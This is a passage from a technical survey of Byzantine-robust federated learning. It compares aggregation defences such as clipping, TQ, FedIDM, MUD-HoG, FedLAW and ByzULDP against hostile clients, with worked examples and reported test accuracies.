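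Mixing gave every rule its highest worst-case accuracy, but it was not the best choice against every attack. Under "A Little Is Enough", the geometric median alone reached 92.0 per cent, compared with 81.3 with mixing and 39.8 with bucketing. Under sign flipping, bucketing gave the geometric median its highest accuracy, at 91.3 per cent. Under the mimic attack, mixing and bucketing both reached 94 to 98 per cent for all four rules. These figures are the highest accuracies at any point in 800 steps. They overstate how well every method would do in practice, because an operator would not know when to stop, and accuracy may have been lower by the end of training.

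The researchers who invented mixing ran these tests. Wang and colleagues, who invented neither method but have a competing rule, tested both on MNIST with 20 clients. They sorted a fraction ρ of the data by label before dividing it among the clients and distributed the rest at random. The attackers used inner-product manipulation with greatly enlarged updates. At ρ = 0.5, every rule with bucketing failed once more than 4 clients were hostile, although the same rules without bucketing tolerated at least 6. This is roughly what we would expect, because 20 clients form ten pairs and five attackers can contaminate half of them. With mixing, the rules kept high accuracy even with 9 hostile clients.

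With 6 hostile clients, mixing improved most rules up to ρ = 0.6, but it helped less beyond that, and the combinations of mixing and a rule failed above ρ = 0.8. Wang and colleagues explain that as honest updates move apart, an honest client's nearest neighbours more easily include hostile ones. Mixing therefore stops working at the level of skew where operators would need it most. Mixing also made the DnC defence less accurate against the attack that exploits skewed updates.

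### Removing noise within a client

Bucketing and mixing combine different clients' updates. Local momentum, by contrast, reduces only the random noise within each client. If σ² is the variance of that noise, Allouah and colleagues show that the expected variance of the honest clients' momentum vectors is at most

$$3\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\left(1+\frac1{n-f}\right)\sigma^2+3G^2 .$$

For eight honest clients with σ² and $G^2$ both equal to 12, the first term is 40.5 without momentum, 2.1 with β = 0.9 and 0.2 with β = 0.99. The second term is 36 in all three cases. A sharper proof might reduce the factor of 3, but $G^2$ would remain.

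A longer average also lags further behind the current model because it includes gradients from older versions. The convergence proof limits this lag by tying the learning rate to β. It allows a rate of about $0.0079/L$ for β = 0.9 but only $0.00083/L$ for β = 0.99, so reducing the noise further with the larger β makes each step about ten times smaller.

Variance reduction can remove the noise more completely. In one common form, each client occasionally computes its full gradient at a reference model. In later rounds it computes the gradient of a small batch at both the current and the reference model, and adds the difference to the stored full gradient. Suppose a client has two examples with the losses $\frac12(\theta-7)^2$ and $\frac12(\theta-9)^2$, so that its best model is 8. If it draws the first example and the reference model is $r$, it sends

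$$(\theta-7)-(r-7)+(r-8)=\theta-8 .$$

The client would send the same value if it drew the second example, so the noise is gone. But a client whose data favour 0 still sends θ, so the two clients' updates differ by 8, as before. With more complicated losses, some noise remains until the current and reference models are close.

Karimireddy and colleagues ran tests with 5 hostile clients out of 25 and data split by label. Momentum alone was not enough against the "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation attacks. Combining it with bucketing worked better, since momentum reduces differences between rounds and bucketing reduces differences between clients.

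### Splitting updates into pieces

How a rule fails when clients' data differ also depends on how many updates it uses. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared several rules on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the clients hostile. Rules that try to keep at least $n-f$ updates, such as Multi-Krum and DnC, admitted many more hostile updates when the clients' data differed. Rules that use fewer, such as the median and Bulyan, excluded the attackers but also some honest clients, which pulled the result away from the mean of the honest updates. Accuracy fell with both kinds of rule.

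Their method, GAS, tries to avoid both errors in three steps:

1. The server divides the model's parameters at random into $p$ sets, which cuts every update into $p$ shorter pieces.
2. It applies a robust rule to each set of pieces and measures how far each client's piece lies from the result. A client's score is the sum of its $p$ distances.
3. It averages the complete updates of the $n-f$ clients with the lowest scores.

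The robust rule thus provides only a point of comparison. It is more reliable on short pieces because, in a long vector, an attacker can hide a large change to a few parameters among small differences in the rest. The final average then includes a larger number of honest clients than a median would.

But adding up the distances creates a different opening. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters in 100 equal sets, and an honest client differs from the yardstick by 1 in every parameter. Each of its pieces is at a distance of 10, so its score is 1,000. A hostile client that matches the yardstick in every parameter but one, where it differs by 900, scores 900. The server would choose the hostile update over the honest one, even though its overall distance from the yardstick is nine times as large.

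GAS also does not make the honest updates more alike. The error in its convergence guarantee still grows with the differences between clients and the noise within each one. If an attacker has one of the lowest $n-f$ scores, GAS leaves out an honest client, probably one with unusual data.

### Choosing a clipping radius

Centred clipping shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them, so its performance depends on the radius τ. Karimireddy and colleagues set τ to $10/(1-\beta)$ in their experiments, which is 100 for β = 0.9. Dividing by $1-\beta$ compensates for a common software implementation of momentum that omits this factor when summing gradients and so produces longer vectors. This choice generally worked, but it failed under label flipping with β = 0.99. The researchers left open the problem of making the radius adjust automatically.

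Theory offers a formula, but the server cannot evaluate it. With $v$ as the current guess and $V$ as the variance of the honest updates, Wang and colleagues use

$$\tau^2=\frac{n-f}{f}\left(\|v-\bar u_S\|^2+V\right).$$

This involves the honest mean, which the server is trying to find. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) describes the same obstacle in networks without a server, where one proposed threshold for shortening updates requires knowing who the attackers are. A more practical scheme shortens a fixed number of the largest updates, equal to twice the maximum number of attackers. It adapts to the updates' current lengths, but it always shortens some honest ones too.

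*Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (2024) instead scales every update to length one before taking a weighted sum, so no client can gain influence by sending a longer vector. With only one parameter, θ, just the sign of each update remains, and if clients are weighted equally, θ moves in the direction most of them favor. Training then ends at the median of the clients' best models, however far away the minority's best model is.

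### The bias of clipping

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, a standard tool for data with outliers. The Huber loss of an update at distance $r$ from $v$ is

$$\phi(r)=\begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } r\le\tau,\\ \tau r-\tau^2/2 & \text{if } r>\tau.\end{cases}$$

Its slope is $r$ up to the radius and τ beyond it, which is exactly the length of a clipped deviation. Each round of clipping is therefore a gradient step on the average Huber loss, and repeated clipping settles at the minimum. (A single clipping step, as many systems use, may stop well short of it.)

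The slope never falls to zero, so a distant update keeps pulling with strength τ. If all the hostile clients pull in one direction from far away, and the honest updates lie within the radius given by the formula above, the result ends up at a squared distance of

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}\,V$$

from the honest mean. In standard deviations of the honest updates, that is a shift of 0.35 when a tenth of the clients are hostile, 0.58 when a fifth are, and 1.41 when two fifths are. It happens even if clipping starts from the true honest mean, and it recurs in every round of training.

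The ten-client example gives the same figure. Clients 1 and 2 send $\theta-8$, clients 3–8 send $\theta$, and the hostile clients 9 and 10 send enormous positive values. The honest mean is $\theta-2$ and $V$ is 12. With a radius of 8, clipping settles at $\theta$, which is 2 above the honest mean.

Wang and colleagues treat this bias as a defect of clipping. But $f/(n-2f)$ is also the smallest κ that any (f, κ)-robust rule can have, so no such rule has a better worst-case guarantee. Their objection is stronger when we consider the particular attack instead of the worst case, because clipping makes this error even when the hostile updates are obvious outliers.

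### A rule that cuts outliers off

The replacement they propose, truncated-quadratic aggregation or TQ, uses a loss that stays constant beyond the radius. Distant updates then exert no pull at all. In each pass, the server moves its guess by

$$\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\|u_i-v\|\le\tau}(u_i-v).$$

In the ten-client example, with the radius set by the formula, TQ ignores clients 9 and 10 and finds $\theta-2$ exactly.

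Attackers can respond by sending updates closer to the rest. Suppose clients 9 and 10 send $\theta+7.9$. Starting from the median, TQ keeps all ten updates and returns $\theta-0.02$, so its error is 1.98, compared with 2 under clipping. The proven κ is accordingly the same for both rules. With a fifth of the clients hostile, it is 4, a weaker guarantee than the trimmed mean's 2.7.

A cut-off is also riskier than clipping for unusual honest clients, because they lose all their influence if they fall outside it. In practice, the server estimates the spread from the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median in each parameter. In the ten-client example, six updates are equal, so this estimate is zero. The server then discards clients 1 and 2 along with the attackers and gets θ, which is again 2 too high. The problem is less extreme with many parameters, and in Wang and colleagues'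 MNIST tests the estimated radius did about as well as the true one.

The table gives some of their results on MNIST, with 6 hostile clients out of 20 and ρ = 0.5. The last column shows the lowest accuracy under any of six attacks.

| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Mimic | Enlarged inner-product attack | Lowest of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (modified) | 92.28 | 91.27 | 93.84 | 50.30 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 92.66 | 92.37 | 86.80 | 86.80 |
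| Trimmed mean | 92.77 | 94.01 | 75.35 | 75.35 |
| Geometric median | 92.31 | 94.24 | 91.07 | 9.55 |
| Huber | 95.11 | 96.26 | 80.17 | 9.82 |
| TQ | 93.42 | 94.95 | 96.38 | 93.42 |

TQ's advantage comes from attacks whose updates stand out. Huber did slightly better against the two attacks whose updates stay within the spread of honest ones, as expected if cutting updates off also removes some honest clients. On CIFAR-10, with 4 hostile clients out of 25 and ρ = 0.4, TQ's lowest accuracy was 68.2 per cent, compared with 53.3 for the geometric median and 42.2 for Huber. Huber again did better than TQ under the two inconspicuous attacks, but by less than two points.

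Not all the results fit the explanation based on bias, under which more attackers should do more damage. Under the enlarged attack on CIFAR-10, Huber's accuracy rose from 11.3 per cent with two hostile clients to 42.2 per cent with four, probably because the attack was designed so that each hostile update was shorter when there were more attackers. Each was $3(n-f)/f$ times as long as the honest mean, or 34.5 times with two attackers and 15.75 times with four. These lengths should have made little difference if clipping had converged with a suitable radius, but the server ran only ten passes per round, which may not have been enough.

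Only TQ's inventors have tested it so far, and none of the six attacks places updates just inside its cut-off. Their results are evidence that TQ works against crude attacks, but not yet that it works against attackers who know the rule.

### The error that remains

Suppose that clients 9 and 10 send θ in the ten-client example. Eight clients then agree, while clients 1 and 2 send $\theta-8$. If the server pairs the clients, at most two of the five averages differ from θ, so the median is still θ. With nearest-neighbour mixing, the eight clients average only one another and stay at θ. GAS and TQ with its estimated radius both keep the same eight. Momentum and variance reduction change nothing, because there is no noise to remove. Training ends at θ = 0 in every case, with an excess loss of 2 if clients 1–8 are honest. The lower bound for this example is 0.5, so a different compromise could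 reduce the error but not eliminate it.

Researchers call bucketing, mixing and TQ optimal because the remaining error grows with $f/n$ and $G^2$ in the same way as the lower bound, but the constants can differ widely. With 2 hostile clients in 100, Krum with mixing is guaranteed only to reduce the squared gradient to about $1.16\,G^2$, while the lower bound is $0.0052\,G^2$, more than 200 times smaller. The guarantee for bucketing also holds only on average over the shuffles.

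Larger models can also make honest clients' gradients more alike, as long as one model can suit all of those clients. When Karimireddy and colleagues widened their network's layers, the measured B² fell, and training loss fell faster despite the hostile clients.

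## Using further evidence to judge clients

In the ten-client example, the server cannot determine whether clients 1–8 or clients 3–10 are honest, because the same messages fit both explanations. Outside evidence can sometimes settle the question, such as trusted data held by the server, records of how clients behaved in earlier rounds, or information about how honest clients differ. Each kind of evidence depends on an assumption, and a defence that uses the evidence fails when that assumption is false.

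### Reference data

Suppose each client in the example holds copies of a single number $x$, with the loss $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$. If clients 1–8 are honest, a quarter of the honest data are 8s and the rest are 0s. If clients 3–10 are honest, all the honest data are 0s. A server with a random sample of honest data can distinguish these cases by checking the sample for an 8. If clients 1–8 are honest, a sample of ten contains no 8 with probability $0.75^{10}$, or about 6 per cent, and a sample of a hundred almost certainly contains at least one.

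But the sample has to come from all the honest clients. If the server got its data from one ordinary hospital, it would hold only 0s and wrongly classify clients 1 and 2 as hostile. The sample must also be large if some honest data are very rare. If one honest example in a thousand is unusual, the server needs about 3,000 examples for a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one.

Defences of this kind usually start from FLTrust, a 2021 method. The server computes an update from its own clean data, measures how similar each client's update is to it by cosine similarity, and averages the clients' updates using these similarities as weights (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *H+*).

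An update's direction alone can be misleading, however. For example, a model might have two parameters, the second of which matters only for a rare disease missing from the server's data. The server's own update is (4, −1). An honest hospital that treats the disease sends (1, 5), which has a cosine similarity of −0.05 to the server's update. A hostile client that wants the model to miss the disease sends (4, −4), which has a similarity of 0.86. A server that discards updates with negative similarity rejects the hospital's update and gives the attacker's a large weight.

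Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *FedIDM*, build the reference data from the clients instead:

1. Each client creates a few synthetic examples whose average features, as computed by randomly initialised networks, resemble those of its real data. It sends these "condensed" data to the server.
2. The server corrects labels that do not fit the appearance of the examples, then trains on the result to obtain a reference update.
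3. It blends each client's update with recent global updates and discards the client if the blend has a negative or zero similarity to the reference.
4. It groups clients with nearly equal similarities, keeps one at random from each group, and removes the updates that most increase the loss on the condensed data. It then averages the rest, weighted by similarity.

In the main test, 250 clients shared CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, and 50 took part in each round. Half the participants were hostile in half of the 1,000 rounds. Under "A Little Is Enough" and two optimised attacks, FedIDM's error rate was about 14 per cent. FLTrust's ranged from 34 to 76 per cent, and the rates for plain averaging, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all exceeded 74 per cent. The last three have no guarantee when half the participants are hostile, so their failure is unsurprising.

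FedIDM's evidence is not really independent, because the condensed data also come from clients. The method relies on false labels being recognisable as wrong. On CIFAR-10, the server corrected 71 per cent of the false labels under one label-flipping attack and 84 per cent under another, while changing less than 1 per cent of the correct labels. These rates are for individual labels, so they do not measure how accurately the server judges clients. If two honest hospitals label the same kind of scan differently, the server might change one hospital's labels to match the other's. Sending condensed data also reveals more about a client's records than sending updates alone.

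The fourth step can also exclude unusual clients. Two updates that point in very different directions can be equally similar to the reference, and the server may keep either one. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy declined as clients' data became more skewed. One of their optimised attacks is meant to be as strong as the target rule allows, but they do not report tuning it to FedIDM's checks.

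H+ works with or without clean data. Its reference can be an update from the server's own data, the average update of a few clients known to be honest, or the output of an ordinary robust rule. To save computation, the server compares only randomly chosen segments of each update with the reference $r$. The similarity of client $i$ is the average, over the parameters $j$ in a segment, of

$$\frac{|r_j|}{|u_{ij}-r_j|+|r_j|},$$

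which is 1 when the two match exactly. The score also includes a penalty based on the segment's length. The server repeats this several times, keeps the highest-scoring clients each time, and averages the complete updates of those that passed every check.

Zuo and colleagues tested H+ on CIFAR-100 with skewed data, where a fifth of the clients were hostile and sent random noise. Adding H+ to Krum raised the best accuracy from 22.2 to 54.4 per cent, and adding it to the median raised it from 22.8 to 54.2 per cent. Random noise is easy to recognise, though, so much of this gain may come from averaging updates from many honest clients instead of relying on one or a few.

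Using a robust rule as the reference adds no outside evidence. In the ten-client example, the median is θ, so clients 3–10 are the most similar to it, and training still ends at 0. Checking random segments can also miss an attack. If the segments cover 1 per cent of the parameters in total, an attacker who copies an acceptable update but makes an enormous change to one parameter escapes the checks in 99 per cent of rounds. The server then averages the whole update, including the change.

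### Behaviour over many rounds

A client's past updates may reveal manipulation that a single update does not. An honest client's updates vary because it draws new batches in each round, but over time they reflect the same underlying data. An attacker may therefore stand out if no fixed dataset could explain its behaviour.

*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a method called MUD-HoG. For each client, the server keeps a short history, which is the average of its last three gradients, and a long history, which is the sum of all its gradients. The server first removes clients whose short histories point away from the median. It then looks for clients whose short histories lie unusually far from the rest, which suggests that they are adding noise. Next, it divides the remaining clients' long histories into two clusters and treats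 the smaller cluster as clients that have changed their labels.

The method also tries to recognise honest clients with poor data, such as blurred photographs. The server gives these clients half their normal weight instead of excluding them, because they may hold examples that no other client has.

The tests divided MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, among 40 clients with α = 0.9, a fairly mild skew. The attackers reversed their gradients, added noise or changed labels. On MNIST, raising the share of attackers from 12.5 to 47.5 per cent lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point, compared with 9 to 12 points with the geometric median.

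With 11 of the 40 clients hostile, the detection ratio, which measures how often the server identified an attacker over all 40 rounds, was between 87.7 and 90.0 per cent. The ratio could not exceed 90 per cent because the server could not decide in time for the first few rounds, so it caught these attackers almost as soon as it could. The ratio does not measure how often the server excluded honest clients.

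The clustering step is likely to mistake honest clients for attackers, because dividing clients into two clusters produces a smaller one even when nobody is hostile. If 30 honest hospitals follow one labelling convention and 10 follow another, the server may treat the 10 as attackers. More rounds will not correct this, because the two groups' histories become more distinct as random noise averages out.

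Attackers can also time their hostile rounds so that their histories look honest. Suppose an honest client's gradient stays close to some vector $g$, and a hostile client sends $g$ for 500 rounds before switching to $-g$. After 50 hostile rounds, the sum of its gradients is still $450g$, so its long history looks honest. Its short history turns negative after only two hostile rounds. But if the client attacks only once every three rounds, its short history is always $(g+g-g)/3$, or $g/3$, which points in the same direction as $g$.

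That tactic does little harm by itself, since the client still contributes $g/3$ on average. If it sends $-1.9g$ instead, it contributes almost nothing. To do lasting damage while passing the direction test, it needs to push the model sideways while keeping the sum of its updates pointing roughly the same way as everyone else's.

A patient attacker's simplest strategy is to invent one dataset and send the correct gradient for it in every round, as the attackers do in the two-groups argument. The attacker's history is then as steady as an honest client's. Gupta and colleagues assume that attackers act in every round and acknowledge that more strategic ones may escape. The attacks they tested did not adapt to the defence.

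### Groups with their own models

Some clients differ because they belong to distinct groups. Readers of political news and readers of sports news, for example, may need different recommendations. In *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*, Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019) train one model for each group. Each client finds the best model for its own data and sends that model to the server. The server clusters these models, then runs robust training within each cluster.

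This removes the conflict in the ten-client example. Clients 1 and 2 get the model θ = 8, and clients 3–10 get θ = 0. If clients 1 and 2 are honest, each group has its best model, and if they are hostile, only they receive the bad one. The server doesn't have to determine who is honest, because the two groups no longer share a model.

However, attackers can join a group, and small groups are the most vulnerable. If a group has $M$ honest clients and all $f$ attackers join it, the hostile fraction of the group is $f/(M+f)$. The guarantee holds only if this fraction is below one half, so there must be fewer attackers than honest members of the smallest group. In the ten-client example, if clients 9 and 10 are hostile and join clients 1 and 2, they make up half the group and the guarantee does not apply.

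A larger example shows how the cost depends on group size. Suppose 100 clients include 15 attackers and two honest groups, of 60 and 25 clients. If each client has $s$ examples and the model has $p$ parameters, the error in a group's model is of the order of

$$\frac{f}{M+f}\cdot\frac{p}{\sqrt s}+\frac{p}{\sqrt{sM}}.$$

An honest client training alone would have an error of order $p/\sqrt s$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 33 per cent of that error for the larger group if all the attackers join it, and 58 per cent for the smaller group if they all join that one instead. A group of ten would have no guarantee, since the 15 attackers would outnumber its honest members.

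The analysis also requires that the groups' best models are far enough apart and that the clustering starts reasonably close to the true groups. Otherwise, attackers could form a distant cluster of their own, which might force two honest groups to share a model if the server looks for a fixed number of clusters. In typical settings, Ghosh and colleagues reduced the estimation error by at least 53 per cent on synthetic data and 33 per cent on Yahoo search-ranking data, but they compared their method only with ones that had no protection against hostile clients.

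### A model of label skew

If clients differ only in how common each label is, their updates have a structure that the server can check. Let $h_c$ be the average gradient for examples of class $c$, and let $p_{ic}$ be the share of client $i$'s data in that class. The client's full gradient is then

$$g_i=\sum_c p_{ic}\,h_c .$$

Every honest client's gradient is a weighted average of the same class gradients, so with ten classes the honest gradients lie in a region with at most nine dimensions, even if the model has a million parameters. An update far outside that region cannot come from honest data of this kind.

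This test accepts an honest client even if it has data from only one rare class, because its gradient is a corner of the region. A rule that favors the majority might reject that client. The server needs to know where the corners are. It can calculate them from a few trusted examples of each class, or it can estimate the region from the clients' updates, but the second method gives attackers a chance to influence the estimate.

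Attackers can still choose any point inside the region. If a fifth of the clients claim to hold only the digit 7, they give that digit as much extra weight as the copies of a one-digit client did in the earlier mimic test.

The formula fails if clients take images with different cameras or label the same scan differently, because $h_c$ then differs between clients. An honest hospital with a different annotation protocol could fall outside the region and look hostile. The formula also fails if clients train for several local steps, because the later gradients depend on the earlier ones. Random batches make the region's boundary less precise.

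### Learned client weights

Another approach is to let training itself decide how much weight each client deserves. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, call their method FedLAW. The server looks for weights $w_i$ that reduce

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal L_i\Big(\theta-\eta\sum_j w_j g_j\Big).$$

This is the weighted loss after a step that uses the same weights. The weights must add up to one, none may exceed a cap, and only a set number of clients may have a weight above zero.

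To update the weights, the server takes a trial step and asks the clients for their losses and gradients at the trial model. A client scores higher if it reports a small loss and if its original gradient points in the same direction as the new weighted average gradient. The server keeps the clients with the highest scores and adjusts their weights to satisfy the limits.

The scores favour clients that agree with the others, which is again a problem for honest minorities. Suppose clients 1–8 are honest and the ten-client model is at θ = 2, the best model for those eight. Clients 1 and 2 each have a loss of 18 and gradients that point against the average, while the others each have a loss of 2. If the server keeps eight clients, it drops clients 1 and 2, and training moves towards 0. Excluding them lowers the weighted loss, but moving away from θ = 2 raises the average loss of the honest clients.

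Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients. The parameter $q$ controlled the skew. At $q=0.9$, 90 per cent of the examples of each class went to one tenth of the clients. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, at $q=0.9$ with 40 per cent of the clients hostile.

| Attack and dataset | FedLAW | Bulyan | Centred clipping | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, MNIST | 87.5 | 87.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
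| Flipped labels, CIFAR-10 | 58.9 | 53.6 | 42.2 | 41.2 |
| Reversed gradients, MNIST | 87.4 | 83.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Reversed gradients, CIFAR-10 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| A Little Is Enough, MNIST | 70.1 | 21.2 | 81.6 | 84.2 |
| A Little Is Enough, CIFAR-10 | 28.3 | 10.0 | 34.1 | 33.0 |

FedLAW did well against reversed gradients and flipped labels, which tend to disagree with the honest average or produce a high loss. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, it did worse than the plain mean on both datasets, probably because those updates stay close to the honest average and are hard to detect from the scores.

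The paper also measures how accurately FedLAW identified hostile clients under four attacks, though not under "A Little Is Enough". It reports the results as precision and recall. They correspond to roughly the following error rates, in per cent, in the same setting. (A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a hidden trigger.)

| Attack | Hostile accepted, MNIST | Honest rejected, MNIST | Hostile accepted, CIFAR-10 | Honest rejected, CIFAR-10 |
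|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Reversed gradients | 10 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Backdoor | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two attacks combined | 19 | 13 | 10 | 11 |

In the worst case, FedLAW accepted about 15 of the 80 hostile clients and rejected about 16 of the 120 honest ones. The harm from rejecting honest clients depends on which ones are rejected as well as how many. On average, 12 honest clients held most of the honest examples of each digit. Rejecting all 12 would remove most of what the model could learn about that digit, while rejecting 16 clients spread across the digits would do much less harm.

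These were standard attacks, but Parsa and colleagues also analyse attackers who adapt to the defence by slightly understating their loss to make up for a misaligned gradient. They argue that any weight such attackers gain makes the misalignment easier to detect in the next round. This argument does not cover attackers whose gradients are well aligned.

The theoretical guarantee is also weak for large groups of attackers. With 80 hostile clients out of 200, a single term in the bound allows a bias of about 18 times the standard deviation of the honest gradients. The best possible (f, κ)-robust rule would limit the bias to 1.4 times.

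FedLAW needs two exchanges with the clients each time it updates their weights. To reduce this communication, the server in the experiments learned the weights during the first 20 rounds and then fixed them. This assumes that attackers start early, because a hostile client that behaved honestly for 20 rounds could keep its weight for the rest of training. For attacks that may start late, the researchers suggest that the server continue to update the weights.

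### Personal models

A client does not need outside evidence to know that its own data are genuine. In personalised training, it can use the shared model only as far as that model helps. Suppose a hospital's own estimate of a parameter has an expected squared error of 4 because it has few patients. The shared estimate has a squared error of $D^2$ for this hospital, partly because other hospitals' patients differ. If the two errors are independent and the hospital gives the shared estimate a weight of $a$, its expected squared error is

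$$4(1-a)^2+a^2D^2 .$$

The best weight is $4/(4+D^2)$. The table compares four weights when $D^2$ is 1 without an attack and 12 with one.

| Weight on the shared estimate | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 |

A weight of 0.8 is best without an attack, but under attack it leaves the hospital worse off than training alone. A weight of 0.25 is best under attack, but without an attack it gives up nearly half the benefit of cooperation. Training alone is completely safe from attackers but gives up the whole benefit.

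In the personalised system described earlier, the penalty λ sets the weight on the shared model. If the hospital's loss is $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$, this weight is $2\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$, so λ = 2 gives 0.8 and λ = 1/6 gives 0.25.

The hospital can choose the shared model's weight by testing several models on patients it left out of training. If an attack ruins the shared model, the test should favour a weight near zero, so the hospital would lose only the benefit of cooperating. But hospitals with few patients, which need the shared model most, cannot test very precisely. Personalisation does not help a new hospital that has no data of its own and must rely on the shared model.

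### Data that the server can check

Some projects need clients for their computing power rather than their private data. If volunteers train a model on public text, the coordinator can choose which examples each volunteer processes and shuffle the data so that honest updates differ only by chance. This removes most of the variation that attackers use to hide malicious updates.

The coordinator can also repeat a client's calculation. If it checks 5 per cent of updates at random, a client that cheats once has a 95 per cent chance of going undetected, but one that cheats in every round has only a 10 per cent chance of going undetected for 45 rounds. Random checks therefore work best against steady manipulation, and only if expelled attackers cannot easily return under new names.

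Alternatively, the coordinator can give the same examples to three clients and recalculate the update itself whenever they disagree. A false answer goes unchecked only if all three clients are hostile and agree on it. If a fifth of a large population is hostile and the coordinator picks clients at random, all three are hostile in 0.8 per cent of cases. This method requires three clients to do each calculation instead of one.

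Honest computers may also give slightly different answers, because different chips round numbers differently. The coordinator's check has to allow for these differences, so attackers can push the model steadily within the permitted range. The effect builds up over many rounds, but the range can be far smaller than the spread between hospitals with different patients. This kind of check is impossible when the data must stay with the client, as in ordinary federated learning.

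### How privacy removes evidence

A client's update can reveal information about its data, so many systems hide or blur individual updates. This protects honest clients but also makes hostile ones harder to detect.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. For example, two clients can agree on a random vector that one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each message looks random, but the vector cancels in the sum. The server can still compute the mean, but it cannot compute a median, compare clients or keep a history of each client's updates.

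A compromise is to reveal only the sum of each small group's updates and apply a robust rule to these sums. If 5 per cent of clients are hostile and each group has ten members, about 40 per cent of groups contain at least one attacker. Larger groups give more privacy but are more likely to contain an attacker. Cryptographic methods can in principle apply a robust rule to hidden updates, but they require too much computation to be practical, according to *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*.

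Differential privacy instead adds random noise, so that the published results reveal little about any one participant. At the user level, it protects everything a client contributes. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of honest data that differ in one client's whole dataset. A training method $A$ has (ε, δ) user-level privacy if, for every set $Q$ of possible outputs and whatever the hostile clients do,

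$$P[A(D)\in Q]\le e^{\varepsilon}P[A(D')\in Q]+\delta .$$

Small values of ε and δ mean that an observer can hardly tell which dataset the client had.

If clients add the noise themselves, honest updates spread further apart. In the ten-client example, the honest updates have a variance of 12, and a rule with κ = 1/3 permits a squared error of 4. If each client adds noise with a variance of 100, their variance rises to 112 and the permitted error to about 37. Local momentum reduces fresh noise, but each round reveals more about the clients, so longer training needs more noise.

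A trusted server can see the individual updates and add noise only to the combined result. The same paper proves that some conflict remains even then. For any private method, there are honest clients for which the expected squared gradient after training is at least of the order of

$$\frac fn\,G^2+\left(1+\frac fn\right)\frac{p\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2},$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters. The first term is the familiar cost of possible attackers. The second is the cost of privacy, which hostile clients increase.

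Suppose a quarter of the clients are hostile, the model has 10,000 parameters, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.0001. Ignoring constants, the first term, which comes from possible attackers, is $0.25\,G^2$ for any number of clients. The second, which comes from privacy, is $0.82\,G^2$ with 1,000 clients and $0.008\,G^2$ with 10,000. A large population can therefore make the privacy term small without reducing the attacker term. A small group of hospitals has too few clients for this, and larger models need more clients for the same accuracy.

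The number of examples per client does not appear in the bound because, in the worst case, each client holds many copies of the same example, and more data reveal nothing new. Both terms contain $G^2$ because the differences between clients that let attackers pass as honest also make honest clients, such as an unusual hospital, identifiable.

The choice of aggregation rule affects how much noise the server needs. In the earlier example with eleven clients at +1 and ten at −1, changing one client's value moved the median from 1 to −1, and the server would need enough noise to hide that shift. With 1,000 clients, 250 of them hostile, changing one client's value moves each parameter of the trimmed mean by at most 1/500 of that change.

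The paper's algorithm, ByzULDP, reduces this influence further. Before applying the trimmed mean, the server blends each client's update with the previous round's published result. If the previous result has a weight of 0.9, one client can change the new result by only a tenth as much, so the server can add less noise. For strongly convex losses, the lasting error matches the lower bound up to constants and a factor of $L/\mu$ when B is small.

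In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 250 of the 1,000 clients were hostile, and each client held data from two classes. All four attacks were standard. With privacy noise, the trimmed mean did best. Of the rules tested in ByzULDP, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping reached useful accuracy. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians did not.

All this requires clients to trust the server with their individual updates. An earlier method avoids the need for that trust by having clients add correlated noise that partly cancels when the server combines their updates. Its guarantee is much weaker when attackers are present. With 250 hostile clients out of 1,000 and a large model, the privacy term in its error bound is about 200 times as large as ByzULDP's, ignoring constants.
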